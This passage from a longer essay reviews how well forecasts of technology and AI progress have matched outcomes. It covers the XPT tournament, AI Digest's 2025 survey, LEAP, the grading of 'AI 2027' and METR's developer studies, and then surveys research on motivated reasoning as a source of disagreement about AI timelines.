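Experts may do better when analysts ask them about what they know. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked specialists how complex a technology's design was and how much customisation it needed, rather than what it would cost. They then used data on how quickly costs had fallen for similar technologies to turn those ratings into forecasts. When they tested the method on solar and wind power, the forecast ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs. Because those costs were already known, the test is less convincing than a forecast made in advance. The method would also be hard to apply to AGI, because there are no similar, completed technologies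 to supply the data.

Over longer periods, technology forecasts have been wrong in the other direction too. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), and the panel decided that fewer than half had arrived on time. "Very likely" must mean more than 50%, so Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, mostly because they expected too much.

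The predictions about computers and communications were much better, and the panel counted about 80% of them as correct. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They rated the overall accuracy as quite high, and it was again higher for information technology than for technology with physical effects. In both studies, judges had to decide afterwards whether loosely worded predictions had come true, so they may have been generous. Still, the results suggest that people can forecast computing reasonably well over decades, perhaps because computer hardware improved so steadily. AI depends on that hardware, but forecasting AGI also requires predicting what the hardware will make possible.

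### Old predictions about AI

Researchers have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His forecast was much too fast, whereas most of the energy forecasts were too slow.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed predictions about AI in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). In a collection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, they found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these put it about 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whether the forecaster was writing in the 1960s or the 2000s. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

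Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding came from a mistaken comparison. They reported that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, and that both groups' dates looked like those of earlier failed predictions. Many people have taken this to mean that AI researchers have no special knowledge about timelines. Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts at all, and that the result came from errors in constructing and reading a spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

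AI Impacts later sorted the forecasters by occupation and found that people who worked specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. Futurists gave dates about as early as the AGI specialists did, while people outside these groups tended to give later dates than AI researchers. The AGI specialists may have given earlier dates because they knew more, or because people who already expected AGI soon had chosen to work on it.

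The other finding, that so many dates fall about 20 years ahead, doesn't depend on that comparison. It suggests that many forecasters were choosing a comfortable distance, since their dates kept moving later as the years passed. But the collection contains only predictions that someone published and someone else later found, and a researcher who thought AI was 80 years away had less reason to write about it. Most of the predictions also gave a single date without a probability, so they can show directional error but not overprecision.

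The pattern of forecasts putting AI about 20 years away is also not an argument against any particular forecast today. If people keep predicting "20 years" for long enough, they will eventually be right, and the forecasters who say it then will look the same as those who were wrong.

### How many misses it takes

A forecaster whose 80% ranges are perfectly calibrated will miss one time in five, so a single miss is weak evidence of overprecision, especially if critics pick it after the fact.

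A series of questions says much more. For ten independent 80% ranges, the chance that a calibrated forecaster gets exactly *k* hits is

P(*k* hits) = C(10, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(10 − *k*)

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the ten ranges are right.

| Hits out of ten | Chance of this many or fewer, if calibrated |
|---|---|
| 7 | 32% |
| 6 | 12% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 4 | 0.6% |

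If a forecaster makes ten predictions with 80% confidence, getting seven right would be unremarkable. Getting five right would be a good reason to suspect overconfidence, but not proof. Among 100 calibrated forecasters, about three would get five or fewer right through bad luck, and a journalist looking for an overconfident expert would find those three first.

How suspicious to be of a forecaster who misses also depends on how common overprecision is. Suppose a reader thinks one forecaster in ten is as overprecise as the finance chiefs, whose 80% ranges were right about 36% of the time, and that the other nine are calibrated. An overprecise forecaster misses a given question 64% of the time, compared with 20% for a calibrated one. After one miss, the probability that the forecaster is overprecise rises from 10% to 26%. Five or fewer hits out of ten would raise it from 10% to about 75%, because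 an overprecise forecaster would do that badly about 89% of the time, compared with 3% for a calibrated one.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI rarely are. Test scores, the length of software tasks AI can complete, and the number of driverless cars all depend partly on whether developers keep finding ways to improve their models. One unexpected advance can push all of them above a forecaster's ranges in the same year.

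Suppose such an advance has a one-in-eight chance of happening, and each range has a 90% chance of missing if it happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of a miss is 1/8 × 90% + 7/8 × 10% = 20%, so the forecaster is still perfectly calibrated. But the chance of five or fewer hits out of ten is now about 13%, four times as high as before. In the extreme case, where all ten questions depend on a single cause, the forecaster gets all ten right 80% of the time and all ten wrong 20% of the time, so ten misses are no stronger evidence of overconfidence than one.

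The same problem affects successes. A forecaster who expected fast progress and got ten AI questions right in a year of fast progress may have made only one good judgment, that progress would be fast. Adding more forecasters doesn't help, because 300 experts who all miss the same question were surprised by only one event. Researchers need outcomes from several years, and from questions that don't all depend on the same advance, to tell whether a forecaster was overprecise or just surprised by one event.

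## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Enough forecasts about AI can now be checked to judge how accurate several groups have been. Experts, superforecasters and the public have mostly underestimated progress on tests of what AI can do. Company leaders have more often predicted dates that were too early. People who expected fast progress have still misjudged its effects outside the laboratory.

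### The 2022 tournament, scored in 2025

Participants in the XPT made their forecasts in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the answers of the 169 experts and superforecasters with the outcomes.

Four of the questions were about difficult tests: MATH (competition maths problems), MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (a contest for school pupils). AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

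| Result | Probability experts gave it | Probability superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters were further off than experts on every test. The four results aren't independent, because better language models improve all of them. Still, the chance of all four happening can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. If each group were a single, consistent forecaster, the superforecasters would have given this set of results a chance of at most 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, and the experts at most 8.6%, or about 1 in 12.

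Across all 38 questions, though, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Expecting little change works well on such questions, but it may have hurt superforecasters on AI.

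Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, but they overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both fields, so they were closer on AI and further off on climate. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore come partly from a general tendency to expect progress, not only from knowing more about AI.

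A sample of educated members of the public did much worse than either group. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, comparable to ranking at the 3rd percentile. This is the tournament's clearest evidence that expertise or forecasting skill helps.

Even so, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The mix of questions helped both rules, and "no change" would have failed on the Olympiad. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but none that it beat extending the trend.

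The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. In one of them, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. The scores so far don't show whose long-range forecasts to trust, because accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with participants' views of long-term risk.

### What short-timeline forecasters expected of 2025

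The XPT participants were forecasting about three years ahead, and few of them had built their forecasts around rapid AI progress. A later survey by AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, tested people who had. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, it collected forecasts for 2025, with 421 respondents after filtering (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's posts on X or its newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes them as fairly junior. Although 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. They are a useful test case because they expected faster progress than nearly anyone else.

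| Question for the end of 2025 | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
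| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, but the near-perfect result on FrontierMath overstates how accurate the forecasters were. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Many of the people whose forecasts were included in the overall median of 40% already knew about this jump. Among people who answered before the announcement, the median forecast was for a score by the end of 2025 that o3 passed before the end of 2024.

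Respondents missed by a wide margin on Cybench partly because they had read that the best score so far was 35%, when a US government institute had already measured 45%. Some also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, because that would attract scrutiny.

Revenue was the biggest surprise. Many respondents expected it to double or triple, but it grew 4.8 times in a year. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was also out of date. Epoch AI puts revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, and even tripling that would have given $19.2 billion, which is far too low. Respondents also expected public concern to grow about fivefold, but it rose only slightly.

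The forecasters also estimated whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and both happened. They gave only a 30% chance of a "high" rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Epoch AI judged that this had happened too, although in May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the question unresolved because OpenAI had rewritten its rating system.

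Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher test scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate, and the later group's slight lead could easily be due to chance. The results are therefore not good evidence for either group's timeline over the other's. Someone can also expect rapid gains on tests but think AGI is decades away, if they believe the tests capture little of what human workers do.

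### Forecasts that AI overtook in 2026

LEAP's forecasts are more recent, and AI has already passed several of them. The median expert forecast a FrontierMath score of 75% in 2030, and the median member of the public forecast 50%. According to Todd, the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd is a member of LEAP's panel and had argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, but AI had already scored about 40% at the end of 2025.

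On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, AI reached the experts' forecasts even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports a survey run from 20 November to 20 December 2025, in which the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

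Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025. The difference may be because the test's problems change over time, but the experts' forecast for 2026 was too low by either figure. However, a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had few problems. At the time of the survey, the four best models had each solved one problem out of 15, and together they had solved three different ones, or 20%. The experts' forecast of 14% was equivalent to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 later solved five.

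The panel's forecasts of how long a software task AI could complete by the end of 2026 were closer. Todd writes that AI reached three hours in April, while most panelists expected this at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the date as 8 May, when METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd is probably using the model's release date. The result exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours and was just short of the medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, with more than seven months of the year left. Superforecasters had the highest median here, although they had been cautious about AI in 2022.

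The final figure may be less certain than that one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities METR tracks are also getting harder to measure.

Forecasts of AI's commercial success were too low again. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

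Counting only the forecasts that AI has already passed can exaggerate how often experts underestimate progress. The best score on a test can only rise, so a forecast of 75% for 2030 turns out too low as soon as a model scores higher. If the best score stalls at 60%, nobody can show that the forecast was too high until the end of 2030. In 2026, LEAP's long-range forecasts will therefore show many underestimates and hardly any overestimates, even if the panel has no bias. The size of the error still counts against the experts, because AI passed their 2030 figure for FrontierMath within about a year.

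Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were too low. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old and new trends. He also tended to expect test scores to rise by a few points each time, but when a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%.

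### A famous mathematics problem, 28 years early

The largest gap between a forecast and an outcome comes from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey. According to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous math problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The median forecast was therefore about 28 years too late, though it doesn't measure how sure the researchers were.

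In August and September 2025, LEAP (2025) asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help solve one, by several dates. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. That is much earlier than 2054, but the milestone was easier because it included assistance, and AI had improved in the meantime. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

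### Predictions that came too early

Company leaders have made most of the well-known predictions of AI progress that did not come true on time. In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked the prediction a little over seven months later in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Redwood interpreted it generously, as a claim about Anthropic alone. AI wrote about 90% of the code on some Anthropic teams, but Redwood estimated that the share across the whole company was closer to 50%.

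The result depends on what counts as code. The share was probably closer to 90% if it includes short scripts that someone runs once and discards. Amodei told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held "on many teams" but not uniformly. Redwood expected Anthropic to reach 90% about 9 to 15 months after the prediction, two to three times Amodei's central estimate of about four and a half months. Amodei had also said that AI *might* be writing essentially all code within a year, which people often repeat as a firm prediction.

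Other leaders' predictions have also been wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions. By August 2026, its compilers had settled five and counted one as correct, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four they counted as wrong were Amodei's prediction about code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

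One success in five is less damning than it sounds, because the compilers chose the "loudest" predictions, and bold claims are more likely to fail than careful ones. Altman's prediction is also hard to judge, since people can disagree about when software has joined a workforce. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the last 18 months. In his view, someone who read their "six months" as anything from six to 18 months would have done well. Some bold forecasts by executives also came true. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's recent success in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

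### Grading "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superhuman by the end of 2027. The monthly detail makes the scenario unusually easy to check. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure actual progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace. At 50%, an advance that the scenario placed six months after publication would take a year.

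*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace the AI 2027 scenario predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion compared with a predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with a predicted 85%. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was two months at most.

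By August 2026, AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may have come from dropping the older predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025. The project also recorded two clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and a survey measure of how much the public cared about AI had not risen as predicted. AI Digest's respondents made the same mistake about public concern.

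A pace of 70–90% doesn't necessarily mean that the authors were too optimistic. They called 2027 their most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of them suggests treating the scenario as roughly "an 80th percentile fast scenario", which means progress should turn out slower about four times in five. The authors are also grading their own work, and the result depends on how they average the predictions. In February, averaging them individually gave 75%, but the authors preferred to average by category because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power.

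Later forecasts by Lifland and colleagues erred in the other direction, underestimating how much AI would speed up progress. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

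This is weaker evidence than a test score. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate plausible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, if the estimate is right, some of the forecasters who predicted the fastest progress underestimated the trend that matters most to their argument.

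### The speed-up that did not appear

Forecasters were also too optimistic about how much AI would help programmers in early 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they worked on. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Economists, AI experts and the developers themselves all predicted that AI would save time, but tasks took 19% longer when developers could use it. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the developers still believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%.

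The trial was small, and METR's confidence interval for the extra time developers took with AI ran from 2% to 39%. The developers used early-2025 tools and already knew their code very well, which left AI less to contribute. The forecasters were wrong about this situation, but the trial doesn't show that AI slowed programmers in general.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for developers who had taken part in the first experiment, and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, warn that these figures are unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the experiment probably missed the people AI helped most. Some participants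 ran several AI agents at once, which made their time hard to measure. After talking to participants, METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before.

METR has since tried comparing two AI models, so that no one has to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what users of its older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experts' 2025 forecasts compared AI with no AI, so this result can't show that they were right, but the experts may have just expected a speed-up too soon.

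The developers' mistake about their own speed also matters for timelines, because some forecasters use what programmers report. For its August model, AI Futures Project considered a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated their coding speed-up at about fourfold. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, assumed only a twofold speed-up, partly because METR's measurements were much lower.

### Too slow, too sure, or both

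Most of these results compare a median forecast with an outcome, which can show whether forecasts were too high or too low but not whether forecasters' ranges were too narrow (overprecision). Carlini (2025), a computer security researcher, found a way to detect overprecision before any questions had resolved. In late 2024 he asked readers of his website for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question was what share of the other contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest.

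The readers' ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could fall inside more than half of them, let alone 90%. Few readers answered "0 to 100%", though anyone could have. Carlini saw the same pattern on his other questions, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought AI was a fad. His readers weren't a representative sample, but the result doesn't depend on whether AI progress turns out to be fast or slow.

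There is strong evidence that experts and superforecasters have underestimated AI's performance on tests. Their central estimates were too low in 2022 and, for the tests that AI has since passed, again in 2025. The evidence that they were overprecise is weaker. Superforecasters gave the Olympiad result only a 2.3% chance, but all four of their misses in the tournament could have come from a single surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. They expected too much of hydrogen and carbon capture, so they do not underestimate every technology.

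The public also underestimated progress on AI tests, and its forecast for FrontierMath was even lower than the experts'. Company leaders overestimated progress, but they rarely give probabilities, so their predictions can't be checked for overprecision. AI Digest's respondents with short timelines did not err consistently in either direction. Their forecasts were close on most tests, too low for revenue and too high for public concern.

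Listing only the events that surprised a forecaster would make almost any forecaster look bad. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each of 40 events a 10% chance should see about four happen. A journalist who wrote about only those four would report that the forecaster gave an average chance of 10% to events that happened, almost exactly the superforecasters' average on the four AI tests. The XPT's organisers set their questions in advance, and the resolved questions included measures of AI progress other than those four tests.

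AI Impacts' surveys show how much the choice of questions matters. In 2016, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Journalists called ChatGPT shocking when it appeared six years later, but Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the whole list and judged the researchers' forecasts "just right" overall. AI could now write school essays, but it still couldn't fold laundry or master the video game Angry Birds.

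## Whether ideology, identity and interest drive the disagreement

People who disagree about AI timelines often attribute the other side's forecasts to its motives. They say that safety researchers expect AGI soon because their friends do, that critics of the technology industry expect it late because they dislike the companies, and that executives expect it soon because they are raising money. They are accusing each other of what psychologists call motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence more generously when it supports a conclusion you want to be true. Motivated reasoning could help explain why well-informed people give dates decades apart. But even if forecasts vary with people's groups or incomes, that doesn't show that a motive produced them.

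### Identity-protective cognition

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues set out a theory of how group loyalty shapes beliefs about facts. Someone who is wrong about climate change suffers almost no harm from the mistake, because one person's opinion has no effect on the climate. But if the people around them treat views on climate change as a sign of loyalty, they can lose their friends' trust, their standing in the community and even work by disagreeing. It is therefore in their interest to read the evidence in a way that keeps them in line with their group. This is called identity-protective cognition, and people may do it without noticing.

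According to the theory, people who reason well have as much to lose as anyone from disagreeing with their group, and they are better at finding support for its beliefs. Teaching people more science might therefore fail to settle such a dispute, or even make it worse.

Kahan and colleagues stress that very few factual questions become tests of loyalty. Americans don't divide along political lines over whether antibiotics work on bacterial infections, for example. The groups that matter may be much smaller than a political party. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* argues that few people define themselves by ideology, and that political outlook is just a convenient proxy for the personal ties that matter to them. For an AI researcher, the important group might be a laboratory or an online community.

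To test the theory, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 US adults a test of numeracy in 2013, followed by a table of invented results. Some people saw results for a skin cream, and others saw results for a ban on carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of this kind of problem:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share where crime increased |
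|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime increased in a smaller share of the cities with gun control, so these figures favour gun control. The experiment's participants had to work out the shares for themselves. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that anyone who only compared 223 with the 75 next to it, or with the 107 below it, would reach the opposite conclusion. They also swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the correct answer sometimes favoured gun control and sometimes counted against it. Overall, 59% of participants got the answer wrong.

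When the table was about skin cream, numerate people did better and politics made no meaningful difference. When it was about guns, people did better if the correct answer suited their politics. In the researchers' statistical model, this estimated advantage was 25 percentage points for people with low numeracy and 45 points for people with high numeracy. Numerate participants seem to have worked through the figures only when they disliked the quick answer. The 20-point difference between the two groups has a 16-point margin of error, so its true size is very uncertain.

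### Attempts to repeat the result

*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) repeated the experiment on five political topics with a nationally representative panel of 2,355 Americans. More numerate people were more likely to answer correctly, by about the same amount whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original topic, the less numerate half of the sample was more biased, but the difference was not statistically significant.

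Stagnaro and colleagues also list ten earlier attempts by other researchers to reproduce the effect. One, in Australia, succeeded, while six failed and three had mixed results. The count depends partly on what counts as success. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration policy. They say they reproduced the effect but did not find that numerate people were more polarised, and Stagnaro and colleagues count this as a failure. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* found no significant differences between Democrats and Republicans in any of its scenarios, which included masks, lockdowns and vaccines.

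Other research also fails to show that better reasoning generally makes people more biased. *Bayesian or biased?* found that after people received new evidence, the political beliefs of those who were more analytical were closer to the beliefs implied by probability theory. *Sorting fact from fiction* (2026) found that people with higher cognitive ability were better at judging whether news was true, even when it contradicted their own position. On some topics, though, higher ability made motivated judgment worse, and complex topics produced more of it than simple ones. AI timelines are a complex topic, so a similar effect is possible there. But there is no good reason to assume that a well-informed AI researcher is more biased than an amateur.

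The simpler claim, that people reason better when the correct answer suits their side, has held up better. In Stagnaro and colleagues' experiment, people were 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. The advantage was still 8 points after the researchers controlled for participants' prior beliefs about the topic.

### The same pattern without a motive

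Allowing for existing beliefs matters because they can produce the same pattern as a motive. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two common types of experiment. In one, researchers describe the same study as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute the same information to either a friendly or a hostile source. Both methods change more than the participant's motive. Participants often already had reason to expect the welcome conclusion, and it is sensible to be more suspicious of a study that contradicts what you have good reason to believe.

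Suppose a research group announces that AGI will arrive by 2035. A reader thinks the group is equally likely to be reliable, in which case it is always right, or worthless, in which case it says "yes" or "no" at random. If the reader's own probability of AGI by 2035 was *p* before the announcement, then by Bayes' rule:

P(group is reliable, given that it said "yes") = *p* / (*p* + 0.5)

A reader who started at 80% should now think there is a 62% chance that the group is reliable, while one who started at 10% should put it at 17%. To an observer, each would appear to trust only the research that agrees with them, even if neither wants AGI to arrive early or late.

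Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a way to separate the two explanations. He asked roughly 1,000 Americans questions with numerical answers, such as how much crime had changed under a particular president. For each question, they gave a figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying the true answer was above or below their figure. The message came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and they had to judge which. Because they considered "above" and "below" equally likely, neither message should have affected their trust in the source.

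In Thaler's experiment, participants thought messages that favoured their own party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. The effect was statistically significant for eight of the nine political topics, and it appeared again when Thaler repeated the experiment with new participants a year later. The bias was larger among stronger partisans, and it also seems to make people overprecise. Participants' 50% ranges contained the correct answer less than half the time, and strong partisans' ranges contained it even less often.

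Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested for biased reasoning by varying the order of information. Someone who weighs evidence properly should end up with the same belief whatever order it arrives in. In their first experiment, people learned which party's politicians supported a real ballot proposition either before or after reading reasons for and against it. The order made no difference, so knowing where their party stood doesn't seem to have biased how they read the reasons.

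In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari left out the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Some learned their side only after reading the information. Among them, those who argued in favour were about 7% more willing to vote for the proposition than those who argued against it. The difference was nearly 12% among people who knew their side before reading. Knowing their side in advance seems to have changed how they took in the information.

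The second result is more worrying for AI timelines. The public hears about timelines mostly from people who regularly argue about them, including executives, campaigners and professional critics. These people may believe everything they say but still have taken in the evidence selectively, because they read it with a case to make.

Researchers still disagree about how common motivated reasoning is in politics. *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (Williams, 2023) defends the theory that party loyalty biases people's beliefs. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) argues that earlier research doesn't justify calling the bias pervasive or inevitable. Thaler's experiment is good evidence that the bias exists, but an effect of 9 percentage points is much too small to explain by itself why one person gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance and another 80%. Small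 biases could add up over years of reading, but a one-off experiment can't measure that.

Thaler's method could test whether the same thing happens with AI. Researchers could ask people with short and long timelines a question with a known answer, such as how much the length of software tasks AI can complete grew in a given year. They would then tell each person that the true figure was above or below their guess. If people with short timelines were more inclined to trust "above" and people with long timelines to trust "below", their existing beliefs about the figure couldn't explain the difference. The question couldn't be about the date of AGI, because nobody knows yet which message would be true.

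### Attitudes to AI and dates for AI

Kahan's theory applies to timelines only where a particular date has become a sign of loyalty. Only 2% of the Americans in Gottfried and colleagues' survey thought AI was advancing too slowly, so Republicans and Democrats can't be on opposite sides of that question the way they are on gun control. One party may still be more worried than the other, but even a large difference in worry would not show that they expect AGI at different times.

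A Swedish survey shows why people's attitudes to AI need to be kept separate from the dates they predict. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 people in 2024 whether AI would bring about six developments, including medical breakthroughs, mass unemployment and superintelligent machines beyond human control, and, if so, when. The researchers grouped respondents by whether they expected five of these developments to happen. About 47% were optimists, 42% expected both benefits and serious harm, and 11% were sceptics who expected little of either.

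Education was the strongest predictor of which group someone belonged to. The odds of being an optimist rather than a sceptic were 2.6 times higher for people with post-secondary education. But neither education nor gender correlated significantly with any of the predicted dates. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later, but their dates for the other five developments were no different. Older people tended to expect superintelligence and mass unemployment sooner. All these correlations were weak, with none stronger than 0.19.

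These comparisons leave out everyone who answered "never", so they can't show whether education affects that answer. For machines that can do every job, 72% of respondents answered "never". Fors Connolly and colleagues also looked at education, gender, age and self-rated knowledge, but not at political party.

Their results count against a simple form of wishful thinking, in which people expect what they want to arrive early and what they dread to arrive late. Swedes who expected higher living standards soon also tended to expect mass unemployment soon (a correlation of 0.59) and uncontrollable superintelligence soon (0.53). Respondents seem to have had a general sense of how fast AI would change things, for better or worse. Some of this may just be a habit of ticking similar boxes, and each correlation includes only people who gave dates for both developments.

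### The camps in the AI debate

Among people who work on AI or write about it, camps are more likely than political parties to affect beliefs about timelines. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field describes online debate as becoming "tribal", with people using "doomer" and "accelerationist" as insults. Such hostility can lead people to treat an opinion about a fact as a sign of loyalty. Four camps come up often, and their members would describe them roughly as follows.

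People in **AI safety** believe that more capable AI brings larger dangers, and that society must prepare in advance because it could not recover from the worst mistakes. Many of them have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. They would reject the charge that they ignore the harm AI already does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes biased hiring, privacy violations and self-driving car crashes in the same framework as human extinction.

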